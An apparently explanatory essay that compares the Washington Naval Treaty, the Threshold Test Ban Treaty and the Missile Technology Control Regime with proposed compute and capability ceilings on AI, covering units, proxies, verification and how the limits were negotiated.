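# Quantitative arms limits as models for ceilings on AI

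## What a quantitative cap is, and three that were tried

Arms control agreements restrict the weapons that states develop, build, hold, sell or use. Some ban a weapon altogether, while others leave it legal but limit a quantity, such as the tonnage of a fleet of battleships, the force of a test explosion, or the range of a missile that one country sells to another. A quantitative cap is a rule of the second kind, which permits a technology but restricts how much of it a party may have, test or export.

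Draft treaties would now apply the same device to artificial intelligence (AI). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) sketched a worldwide ceiling on the computation used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is longer and includes numerical limits. Leading laboratories are discussing ceilings too. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed "common limits" on measured capability for OpenAI and its rivals, and Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

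### Caps, bans, limits on use and trigger thresholds

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts arms control by the stage of a weapon's life at which a rule applies. Nonproliferation agreements stop the underlying technology from spreading. Bans, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, leave the technology accessible but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties permit production but limit quantities in peacetime. Other agreements regulate how armies use a weapon in war.

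Compliance with a cap is harder to check than compliance with a ban. A single forbidden weapon proves that a ban has been violated, but finding a battleship doesn't prove that a cap has been exceeded. Someone must weigh the ship, add it to the others and compare the sum with the permitted total, and each step can be disputed. CNAS holds that simple rules with an obvious focal point ("no gas") last better than ambiguous ones. A cap, though stated as a number, is only as clear as the agreed method for calculating the total.

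Limits on use govern what a state does with its weapons, not what it holds. Police may lawfully fire riot-control agents at a rioting crowd, for example, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use them against enemy combatants. Such limits are tested during war, and several have failed. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to restrict submarine attacks and the bombing of cities from the air. CNAS found that they held back at first but gave up once fighting showed how hard it was to operate submarines and aircraft within the rules. A cap on holdings takes effect earlier, in peacetime, when a government decides what to build.

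Above a trigger threshold, an activity stays legal but brings duties such as reporting or testing. The nuclear test treaty of 1974 came to contain both a cap and triggers. It prohibited tests above 150 kilotons. Its later verification rules, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), added on-site inspection for any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and two kinds of yield measurement above 50. A 60-kiloton test was therefore legal, but with the other side's experts and instruments present. The draft by Scher and colleagues also combines the two, prohibiting AI training above one amount of computation and requiring approval and monitoring above a lower one. People often mistake a trigger for a cap because both are numbers, and this makes a rule look stricter than it is, since a law can include a threshold without restricting the activity.

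### Three caps

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It took effect on 17 August 1923, when they deposited their ratifications, and was to run until at least the end of 1936. The treaty, printed in London as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limited each signatory's total tonnage of capital ships, in practice battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Tonnage was measured as "standard displacement", which excluded a ship's fuel. Aircraft carriers had separate, smaller totals. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a calibre over 16 inches.

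This was a binding treaty that limited the parties' own fleets. It named the capital ships each navy could keep and required the three largest navies to dispose of all their others, including those still under construction. The limits on smaller warships were much looser. None could exceed 10,000 tons, and new ones could carry no gun above 8 inches, but the treaty set no total for them, so a navy could build as many as it could pay for.

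The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Despite its name, the treaty was a cap, which from 31 March 1976 prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons and permitted the rest. Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, and a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT. The limit was about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It was a small fraction of the largest American test, which reached 15,000 kilotons in 1954, and the largest Soviet one, which reached about 50,000 in 1961. A 1963 treaty had already banned the two countries' tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, so the new limit covered the only place they could still test.

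Neither government ratified the treaty for many years. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit while ratification was pending. The cap rested on these two pledges for more than fourteen years. The two sides agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December of that year.

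The treaty limited tests but not the number or power of the warheads that either side already had, and a government could have added thousands more without breaking it. In its 1976 explanation, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the US government argued that the limit would significantly reduce the explosive force of the new warheads that the two countries could otherwise develop, because military planners want warheads they have tested. The treaty also required each side to keep the number of its tests "to a minimum", but set no figure against which to measure compliance. A companion treaty, concluded in 1976, put the same 150-kiloton limit on individual explosions for peaceful purposes such as engineering works, because a nuclear device for moving earth is essentially the same as a bomb.

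The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and 35 states now belong. By its own description it is "an informal political understanding", not a treaty, and it has no legally binding obligations. Members agree on a common export policy, and each applies it through its national law. The strictest part of the policy covers Category I, chiefly rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments should start from a strong presumption that they will refuse any request to export these systems.

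A presumption is weaker than a prohibition. The only exports that members rule out absolutely are factories for making Category I systems. For everything else, the MTCR's *guidelines for transfer* leave the decision to "the sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* adds that no member can veto another's sale. Nor does the regime restrict what members build for themselves. A member can deploy missiles of intercontinental range and remain in good standing. (The United States has made its support for some new members conditional on their giving up missiles of the Category I class, but that is American policy and it has had exceptions.)

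The missile regime is therefore a borderline case of a cap. In CNAS's scheme it would be closest to nonproliferation, and its lesser tier, Category II, works more like a trigger, because a complete missile with a range of 300 kilometres but a smaller payload needs an export licence and a case-by-case review. The regime belongs with the other two because its members set their main limit in numbers, on a technology that they kept making and, below the limit, selling.

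### How developers make an AI model, and how they count the computation

A current AI model is a very large network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between the units, known as weights, determine what the model does with an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how software sets the weights during training by adjusting them slightly whenever the model makes mistakes.

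Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, largely text from the internet, and a language model has to predict what comes next in each text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. Human raters can judge the answers, or a program can check them if they are mathematics or computer code. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage at which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully.

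Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also uses computation, and the amount is not fixed. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can often solve a harder problem if its operator lets it run longer.

Anyone who drafts a ceiling has to decide which of these stages it covers. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier improvements came mostly from bigger pretraining runs, while recent ones have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A limit on training alone would not restrict the computation a model uses when it runs. A limit on how well the base model predicts text would be narrower still because, as Kaplan points out, that score does not depend on reinforcement learning.

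The unit for training computation, or "training compute", is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. This is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. The word "compute" can be confusing because people also use it for the chips themselves and for their speed in operations per second.

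The totals are so large that people quote them in powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations a second would need a billion seconds, nearly 32 years, to reach 10^24. Ten thousand such chips running nonstop would reach it in about 28 hours.

Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the total by ten, so 10^24 is a hundred times 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They describe models of this size as "only slightly above" their proposed limit of 10^24. That is fair on a scale of powers of ten, but the models used about four and five times the limit, and a navy that exceeded its tonnage limit by that much would have ended the treaty. The coarse scale also suits the evidence, because developers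 publish so little about training that outsiders have confident estimates for only some models.

### The working parts of a cap

A cap, whether on warships or software, needs a unit and a limit expressed in that unit. It needs a way to measure quantities such as a ship's weight or an explosion's size, which the owner has a reason to misreport. It needs a response to evasion, whether the evasion is secret or follows the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. It also needs a procedure for changing the limit and for leaving the agreement, because technology and politics change after the signing.

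The treaty texts and the missile regime's own documents filled these places very unevenly.

| | Washington Naval Treaty | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Missile Technology Control Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tons of standard displacement | Kilotons of yield | Kilograms of payload and kilometres of range |
| Number | 175,000 to 525,000 tons of capital ships, depending on the country; 35,000 for one new ship | 150 | 500 and 300 |
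| Way of measuring | Each party declares the displacement and dimensions of its new capital ships and carriers | Each party monitors the other's tests from afar, with the help of exchanged data; on-site inspection under the 1990 protocol | Each exporting government judges for itself |
| Response to evasion | No specific clause | Consultation and inquiries | Consultation between the members concerned |
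| Change and exit | A conference after eight years to consider technical developments; two years' notice to end the treaty, at the end of 1936 or later | Renewable terms of five years; withdrawal on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten a party's supreme interests | Changes by consensus of all members; no legal obligation to cancel |

None of the three agreements set a penalty for exceeding its limit. A party that suspected cheating could ask questions and, if the answers did not satisfy it, try to leave the agreement. The closest thing to a penalty came from outside the agreements. The Arms Control Association notes that US law requires the government to sanction those who export controlled missile items to certain countries, whether or not the exporter belongs to the regime.

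## Why tonnage, yield and missile range stood in for military power

Nobody can measure military power directly, because it depends on crews, geography, supplies and luck as well as weapons. Rival governments will also rarely agree on how much of it either one has. Arms treaties therefore limit a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that can't be measured directly.

A good proxy has to pass three tests. A suspicious rival must be able to measure it, or at least detect a gross lie about it. More of it must mean more danger, even as technology changes. And a government that reaches the limit must find it hard to get the same power from something the limit doesn't cover. Few quantities do well on all three tests, because the things a rival can measure from outside seldom decide a war. Training compute, the unit in several AI proposals, has to pass the same tests.

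### Tonnage

A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so naval architects call a ship's weight its displacement. Displacement was a better unit than a count of ships. The American battleships on the treaty's list ranged from the 20,000-ton *Delaware* to the 32,600-ton *Maryland*, and a limit on the number of ships alone would have encouraged every navy to build the largest ones it could.

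Weight worked as a proxy for a battleship's power because guns, armour and speed all add weight. Bigger guns need bigger turrets and a stronger hull to absorb the recoil, and armour is thick steel. More speed takes more engines and boilers and usually a longer hull, which needs more armour to cover it. With the total fixed, a designer who wanted more of one had to accept less of another, at least until designers learned to save weight elsewhere. A limit on tonnage therefore restricted all three together, without anyone having to measure the armour inside a foreign warship.

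But a ship's weight changes every day as it burns fuel and uses up stores, so the negotiators had to say when to weigh it. The definition appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the American government's printing of the treaty. Standard displacement is the displacement of a ship that is complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with its engines, guns, ammunition, provisions, drinking water and all the stores it would carry in war, but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board". (Feed water is what the boilers turn into steam, and ships carried a reserve of it.)

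A ton meant 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms. In the 2,000-pound tons common in American commerce, a battleship at the 35,000-ton limit would have weighed 39,200 tons. Even with this definition, the first totals weren't strictly comparable, because ships already complete in 1922 kept the tonnage that their own navies had given them under national rules.

The treaty excluded fuel because the Americans objected to counting it, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog. The obvious method was to weigh ships with part of their fuel and supplies aboard, but the American delegates pointed out that their ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italy's would stay in the Mediterranean. Suppose each country built a 10,000-ton cruiser, and the American one needed 2,000 tons of fuel and the Italian one 1,000. If fuel counted, the Americans would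 have 8,000 tons left for hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italians 9,000. If it didn't, both would have 10,000.

The exclusion therefore helped the United States and any other navy with long distances to cover, while short-range fleets lost an advantage. It was a compromise, and Naval Gazing judges that the American ship would still have been the weaker of the two, though by less, presumably because larger fuel tanks need a larger hull and the hull counted toward the limit. The article adds that no ship was ever in the standard condition, which existed only for comparison.

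Because tonnage excluded fuel, it also stood for a fleet's strength in battle rather than its ability to get there. Japan had reason to care about reach, since an American fleet would have to cross an ocean to attack it. The treaty limited reach separately, by freezing fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands.

The negotiators also limited gun calibre to 16 inches, because a tonnage limit alone would have let navies compete by using the same weight for fewer, larger guns. For shells of the same shape, weight rises with the cube of the diameter, so an 18-inch shell would be about 40% heavier than a 16-inch one.

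Calibre also helped determine which ships fell under the cap. The treaty defined a new capital ship as one that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. Without the second condition, a navy could have mounted battleship guns on a 9,000-ton hull and kept it out of the total. Similarly, Naval Gazing explains that the limits on aircraft carriers' guns stopped anyone from adding a flight deck to a battleship and calling it a carrier.

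These rules covered the substitutions the negotiators could foresee. They also restricted the rebuilding of old ships, allowing up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against aircraft and submarines but, with a few exceptions, no thicker side armour and no change to the main guns. Even so, a ship could become more powerful at almost the same weight. As aiming instruments improved, gunners could hit targets farther away, and navies wanted to tilt the guns on their older ships higher to use the extra range. The United States at first considered this illegal but later accepted Britain's view that it was allowed.

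Tonnage was fairly measurable. A new capital ship's declared length, beam and draught (the depth of hull under water) had to be consistent with its declared displacement and with what a foreign attaché could see. Draught was the easiest to falsify. The blog estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by misstating draught, and that a larger excess would become increasingly obvious. The checks therefore limited cheating, though they left room for a large excess.

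### Yield

Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit the yield of nuclear tests when a larger agreement was out of reach. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that both had hoped to limit strategic weapons at their 1974 summit, but neither had a consensus at home about what nuclear forces his country should have. They wanted a quick agreement to show that the summit had succeeded. Yield suited them because seismic stations around the world readily detect a 150-kiloton underground explosion, and the strength of the signal gives an estimate of its size.

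A larger explosion destroys more, so yield also seems a natural measure of danger. It is less useful for measuring the threat to missiles in hardened underground silos, because a warhead has to land close to a silo to destroy it, and how close it lands depends on the missile's guidance.

Hafemeister, in *Science and society test VIII*, a physics paper from the early 1980s, explains the formula that witnesses used to compare missiles in Senate testimony on the SALT II arms treaty. It gives a warhead's "lethality" against hard targets, K:

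K = Y^(2/3) / CEP^2

Y is the yield in megatons (thousands of kilotons). CEP, or "circular error probable", is the typical miss distance in nautical miles (about 1.85 kilometres each), measured as the radius of a circle within which half the missiles land.

The exponents come from geometry. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, so close to the blast the pressure is roughly proportional to Y/r^3, where r is the distance. If a silo can withstand a pressure H, the warhead destroys it within a radius proportional to (Y/H)^(1/3), which encloses an area proportional to (Y/H)^(2/3). The missiles scatter over an area proportional to CEP^2. Dividing the first area by the second, and leaving out H because it describes the target and not the missile, gives a lethality of Y^(2/3)/CEP^2.

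Accuracy therefore matters much more than yield. Cutting the yield eightfold divides K by 8^(2/3), or 4. Halving the miss distance multiplies K by 2^2, also 4, so the two changes cancel out. A 1.2-megaton warhead with a CEP of 0.3 nautical miles has a K of about 12.5. A 150-kiloton warhead, at the treaty's limit, has the same K if its CEP is 0.15 nautical miles.

Hafemeister also gives the probability that a single warhead destroys a silo:

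P = 1 − e^(−K / (0.22 × H^(2/3)))

H is in pounds per square inch, and Hafemeister puts it at about 2,000 for the silos of the American Minuteman missile. Either of the two warheads above would have about a 30% chance of destroying one of these silos, provided that the missile worked. If engineers halved the miss distance again, the 150-kiloton warhead's chance would rise to about 76% with no increase in yield. In Hafemeister's own example, a Soviet SS-18 missile attacking a Minuteman silo, a 10% reduction in miss distance raises the probability of success by 11.3%, while a 10% increase in yield raises it by only 3.8%.

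Much of this improvement came before the treaty. By Hafemeister's figures, the typical miss of American missiles shrank from about 5 miles in 1954 to a quarter of a mile in 1970, a factor of 20, while the yield of their warheads fell about a hundredfold, from 9 megatons to between 50 and 335 kilotons. Against equally hard targets, the gain in accuracy would have allowed the yield to fall by a factor of 20^3, or 8,000. Hafemeister infers that the United States used the difference to attack harder silos and to be surer of destroying them. The threat to silos therefore grew as yields fell, and the treaty signed in 1974 limited yield when weapon designers were already reducing it.

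A government could also make up for lower yield with more warheads, which the treaty did not limit. Against a city, where precise aim matters less, the area one warhead destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its yield, so several smaller warheads destroy a larger area than one warhead with the same total yield. Ten 150-kiloton warheads destroy about 2.15 times the area that one 1,500-kiloton warhead does.

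Accuracy mattered more than yield, but a treaty limiting it would have been very hard to write because accuracy, unlike yield, could not be reliably measured. Circular error probable (CEP) is a statistic about many launches, and a rival who watches a test can see where the warhead comes down but not where its owner was aiming. Even the owner can't be certain how accurate its missiles would be in a war. Hafemeister notes that neither side had fired its missiles over the North Pole, the wartime route, where small errors in the map of the Earth's gravity could shift the whole pattern of impacts away from the target.

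The treaty was also weak because it limited only tests. Van der Vink and Paine write that its "already marginal" significance diminished because weapon designers got better at extrapolating from small tests to large yields and missiles became more accurate. They quote the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, who testified in 1987 that high-yield tests held just before the limit took effect had supplied enough data to certify new warheads, including those for the MX and Trident II missiles.

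Yield still matters even though guidance has improved. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) argue that modern guidance has made it far more feasible to destroy an enemy's nuclear arsenal than it was in the Cold War, but they reject the claim that conventional bombs could now do this. The most powerful conventional bombs explode with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with roughly 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon. The larger blast leaves a margin for error when jamming or bad weather reduces accuracy.

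But 300 tons is one five-hundredth of the treaty's limit, so the difference that matters to Lieber and Press lies far below it. They also argue that accurate nuclear strikes could produce almost no fallout and far fewer deaths. If they are right, a small warhead may be more dangerous than a large one in one respect, because a leader might be more willing to use it.

### Range and payload

The missile regime's two numbers mark the least that a missile must do to deliver a simple nuclear weapon to a useful target, and were never meant to rank countries by strength. Richard Speier spent ten years on the regime's design, negotiation and implementation, and wrote a first-hand history of the talks, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). He explained the numbers in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (1997). A "relatively unsophisticated"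 nuclear warhead weighs 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact theatres where a country might use nuclear missiles. The limits restricted the Scud, a Soviet missile that many countries had bought.

A Canadian government release, reported in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga 1994), gives a slightly different account. Like Speier, it held that new nuclear states would probably begin with heavy, crude weapons. But it matched 300 kilometres to the distances in a majority of likely theatres, whereas Speier had only the most compact theatres in mind. Speier's version fits a minimum better, since a threshold based on the typical war would miss smaller ones. The Canadian version reveals more of the bargaining, since it also described the figure as a convenient and workable basis for export controls.

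A missile's range and payload are easier to establish than the weight of a rival's battleship, because an exporting government can get the design data from the company that wants to sell the missile. But either number is not very useful without the other, because a missile flies farther with a lighter load.

The regime's founders applied the numbers to what a system could do, whatever its purpose. Speier explained that they included civilian rockets and drones because a space launcher is interchangeable with a ballistic missile, and a reconnaissance drone with a cruise missile. This kept buyers from simply substituting civilian systems for missiles, but it also restricted some harmless exports. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020) described for the State Department how the United States had been trying to reform the controls for one class of drones.

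The Missile Technology Control Regime excluded one large substitute for missiles from the start, piloted aircraft. A country that couldn't buy a missile could still buy a plane that carried a bomb as far. The 500-kilogram threshold left another gap because it was based on the weight of a crude nuclear weapon, and chemical and biological warheads can weigh much less. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, recounts how inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found designs for such warheads on a variety of missiles. The regime's members responded in 1992 and 1993 by adding a test of the buyer's intentions, which applies to missiles of any size.

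These measures can also overstate a threat. Spector lists Saudi Arabia and South Korea among the states that had powerful missiles in 2018 but no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to put on them. If such states really have given up those weapons, Spector argues, their missiles pose no immediate danger of the kind the regime exists to prevent.

### How long each unit kept its meaning

Of the three measures, yield was useful for the shortest time. Accuracy already mattered more than yield against silos before the two leaders signed the treaty, and the 150-kiloton limit kept restricting test explosions long after yield had become a poor measure of the threat from missiles.

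Tonnage lasted longer as a measure, and was a reasonable guide to how two fleets of battleships would fare against each other for as long as the Washington treaty was in force. Aircraft made it a poorer guide to naval power by making battleships matter less. The negotiators had some inkling of this, since they classed all existing carriers as "experimental" and let navies replace them at any age. They also let each navy convert into carriers two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan's two conversions, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, were among the six carriers whose aircraft sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, nearly twenty years after the treaty was signed.

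The missile thresholds worked for chemical and biological weapons for only about five years before the members had to supplement them. They have held up for decades against the danger they were designed for, a new nuclear state with a heavy first bomb, and Spector found the basic framework still in force in 2018. This is probably because they are based on a beginner's weapon. A first bomb tends to be heavy whenever a country builds it, unless the country can get a better design from someone else. Tonnage and yield, by contrast, measured the most advanced navies and arsenals in the world, whose engineers were constantly working to get more out of each ton and kiloton.

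## How the permitted amounts were chosen

After governments agree on a unit, they still have to agree on a number. The bargaining of 1921 and 1974 partly supports the sceptical view that governments choose limits that require little change, either what they already have or a level they never planned to exceed. But in 1922 three navies also agreed to scrap dozens of battleships.

### The ratio between the fleets

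Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 with a complete plan. According to Ferris (2016), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, Hughes had kept it so secret that Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, had to work out Britain's policy while waiting to reply.

Hughes's plan, which the US Senate printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), rested on four principles. The three largest navies would abandon every capital ship they were building or planning, and would scrap some of their older ones. The size of the remaining fleets would reflect existing strength, measured by capital-ship tonnage. Hughes also wanted a "naval holiday" of at least ten years in which nobody would start a new capital ship.

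He then named the ships to be scrapped. The United States would scrap all 15 capital ships it had under construction, after spending more than $330 million on them. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped in all, which would leave Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. Later replacements could not take the British and American fleets above 500,000 tons each, or the Japanese fleet above 300,000.

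Hughes started from existing fleets because he thought any other basis would reopen the competition. Every navy could find grounds for wanting more ships. In a telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that the alternatives were to go on competing or to stop "where we are", and that a ratio derived from "general assumptions of national needs" would mean going back to competitive building.

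But "where we are" depended on whether unfinished ships counted. Hughes gave credit for work already done on them, and the United States had the most such ships. On that basis, he wrote, Japan's true ratio to the United States was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", so an offer of 60% was generous. If only finished ships counted, the tonnages in the American proposal and the treaty put Japan's fleet, including its newest battleship, at 63% or more of the American one. The status quo could be measured in more than one way, and Hughes had chosen a method that favored the United States before he made his concession.

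### What Japan received for accepting 60 per cent

Naval Gazing explains that Japan wanted 70% because its planners had calculated that they needed this much to win a battle in the western Pacific against either of the larger navies. Ferris adds that naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could fend off an American fleet.

In early December, the head of the Japanese delegation, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, told Hughes and Balfour that he believed in 70% himself, and asked how he could justify 60% to the Japanese public. He suggested that it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In return, Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and some other islands unfortified. This account comes from minutes that an official read out at a later State Department meeting, which the American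 diplomat Pell recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

He got most of this. The final treaty froze bases and fortifications in Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups, but exempted Hawaii. The freeze made up for some of the missing tonnage because an American fleet that crossed the Pacific would have no strong base near Japan to repair damaged ships. The U.S. Naval Institute judges that this improved Japan's odds in the battle both navies expected.

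The United States may have given up little by making this concession. At the meeting that Pell recorded, an American admiral said that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and a general said that the army considered them indefensible. Both were speaking in hindsight, though, and another participant thought that in 1922 the United States had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific for a promise of political stability.

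Hughes also had help from a secret codebreaking office, run by Herbert Yardley and funded by the State and War Departments, that was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. On 2 December it decoded a message that Tokyo had sent to Kato on 28 November. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, the message authorised Kato to accept a ratio of 5:5:3, or 60%, if pressed. Hughes held firm, and Japan agreed about a week later.

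There are good reasons to doubt that the decrypt was decisive, even though the sequence of events makes it look that way. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, argues that Hughes used such messages mainly to confirm a plan he had settled before the conference and hardly changed. The telegram to Tokyo supports this, since Hughes was already calling the ratio "essential" in November. Ferris points out that Britain and the United States both insisted on 5:5:3 and that the *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would retreat. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, rates the decrypts as "of mixed importance" because some arrived after the press had reported the same facts. The decrypts probably made it easier for Hughes to refuse a compromise at 65%, but they were not the source of the 5:5:3 ratio.

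### From one battleship to the final totals

Japan's *Mutsu* changed the totals. Hughes had listed her for scrapping as an unfinished ship, but Kato replied that she had steamed 500 miles under her own power and was already in commission. Naval Gazing adds that schoolchildren had helped pay for her and that scrapping her would have hurt public morale.

Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older battleship, the *Settsu*. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more ships of its newest class and scrapped two old ones, while Britain, which had no modern battleship under construction, could build two if it scrapped four. The negotiators raised the limits on replacement by 5%, to 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, but kept the ratio the same.

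The final figures below come from the lists in the *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*. The American and British figures each include that country's two new ships and exclude the ships that those two replaced. The treaty lists the French and Italian fleets in metric tons, which are converted here.

| | Capital ships kept | Tonnage of those ships | Limit on capital-ship replacements (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
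|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,850 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 20 | 558,950 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Four of the five fleets started above their limits. This was legal because the limits applied to replacement tonnage, and old ships could stay until they were due to be scrapped. The treaty's timetable ran to 1942, when Britain and the United States would each have 15 capital ships and Japan nine. At 35,000 tons a ship, that is exactly 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. Until then the 5:5:3 ratio was only approximate, and the Japanese fleet began at about 57% of the American tonnage and 54% of the British.

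Hughes had left France and Italy out of his opening plan because the war had disrupted their navies. Each ended up with enough tonnage for five new ships and permission to start building in 1927, during the building holiday. France accepted its number grudgingly. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests and could not be extended to other kinds of ship.

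### Limits on single ships

The limit of 35,000 tons for a new capital ship was in Hughes's first proposal and survived unchanged. It fitted nearly all the ships that the parties kept. Only Britain's *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, was larger, and the treaty allowed her as an existing ship. The next largest were the *Mutsu* and her sister *Nagato*, at 33,800 tons.

The limit was strict, however, compared with the ships that navies were about to build, and designers had to go back to smaller ones. The four ships that Hughes asked Britain to cancel would have averaged 43,000 tons, and the seven new Japanese ships on his list about 41,000.

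Hughes proposed limiting cruisers and destroyers together to 450,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 270,000 for Japan. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the others wanted to allow, and the dispute became so heated that the conference dropped these limits. It did not limit submarines either, after Britain tried to ban them and France in particular objected. Hughes had not proposed a limit on naval aircraft, because navies could so easily adapt commercial ones.

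The conference could agree only to limit the size of each cruiser, to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Naval Gazing traces this limit to Britain's *Hawkins* class. A navy whose large cruisers already fit under a ceiling gives up nothing at first, but the ceiling sets a size for every other navy to build up to, as they soon did.

Aircraft carriers were too new for limits to be based largely on existing fleets. Hughes first proposed 80,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 48,000 for Japan. The treaty raised these figures by more than two-thirds. A new carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, so the final totals allowed five ships of that size for each of the two larger navies and three for Japan. Each party could also have two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, including any capital ships it converted. Two such conversions would have used up 66,000 of the 80,000 tons Hughes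 first proposed. The higher total let navies reuse their unfinished hulls and still build more carriers.

### From 75 to 150 kilotons

The proposed limit on the size of nuclear tests doubled within the American government before the Soviet side had answered. Van der Vink and Paine report that the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow in 1974. Overnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned from Washington that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150, and Kissinger raised the offer.

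Van der Vink and Paine write that seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor a limit at any of the three levels, so verification did not require the change. They think the United States most likely chose 150 kilotons because that limit would interfere least with its own weapons programme.

The United States could already no longer hold its largest tests in Nevada, because big explosions there had damaged buildings in Las Vegas. It could use Amchitka Island in Alaska instead, but testing there raised political and environmental problems. The Soviet Union had the remote Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where American analysts thought it had exploded devices of about 3,000 kilotons underground. A limit of 150 kilotons therefore removed a possible Soviet advantage, while the United States gave up tests that it already found hard to hold.

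The limit took effect only on 31 March 1976, officially to leave time for the companion treaty on peaceful explosions. For almost two years before that, both governments could test underground at any yield, and they used the time to try out their next generation of warheads and bombs. The American ones had yields of about 300 to 1,050 kilotons, roughly two to seven times the coming limit.

These tests supplied the data for the MX and Trident II warheads, as well as what the Livermore laboratory needed to certify the B83 bomb. The laboratory assumed that Soviet designers had done the same. By the time the cap applied, each side believed that the other already had the high-yield data it needed for its next weapons, so small errors in measuring later tests seemed less important. Testing below the limit continued at a steady pace, with about 220 American and 278 Soviet explosions over the next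 14 years.

A limit of 75 kilotons with immediate effect would have been a greater sacrifice, because it would have halved the largest permitted test and prevented the rush to test before the limit began. It is less clear how much it would have held back new weapons, since designers were getting better at predicting large yields from small explosions.

### How much the parties gave up

The test limit fits the sceptic's expectation almost perfectly, but the naval treaty does not. The United States had to dispose of 15 of the 33 finished capital ships the treaty listed for it, Britain 20 of 42 and Japan 10 of 20. Two of the British ships, the *Erin* and the *Agincourt*, were only seven years old, while the treaty's normal replacement age was 20. The United States also gave up 13 unfinished capital ships and Japan six, though each country could convert two of these into aircraft carriers.

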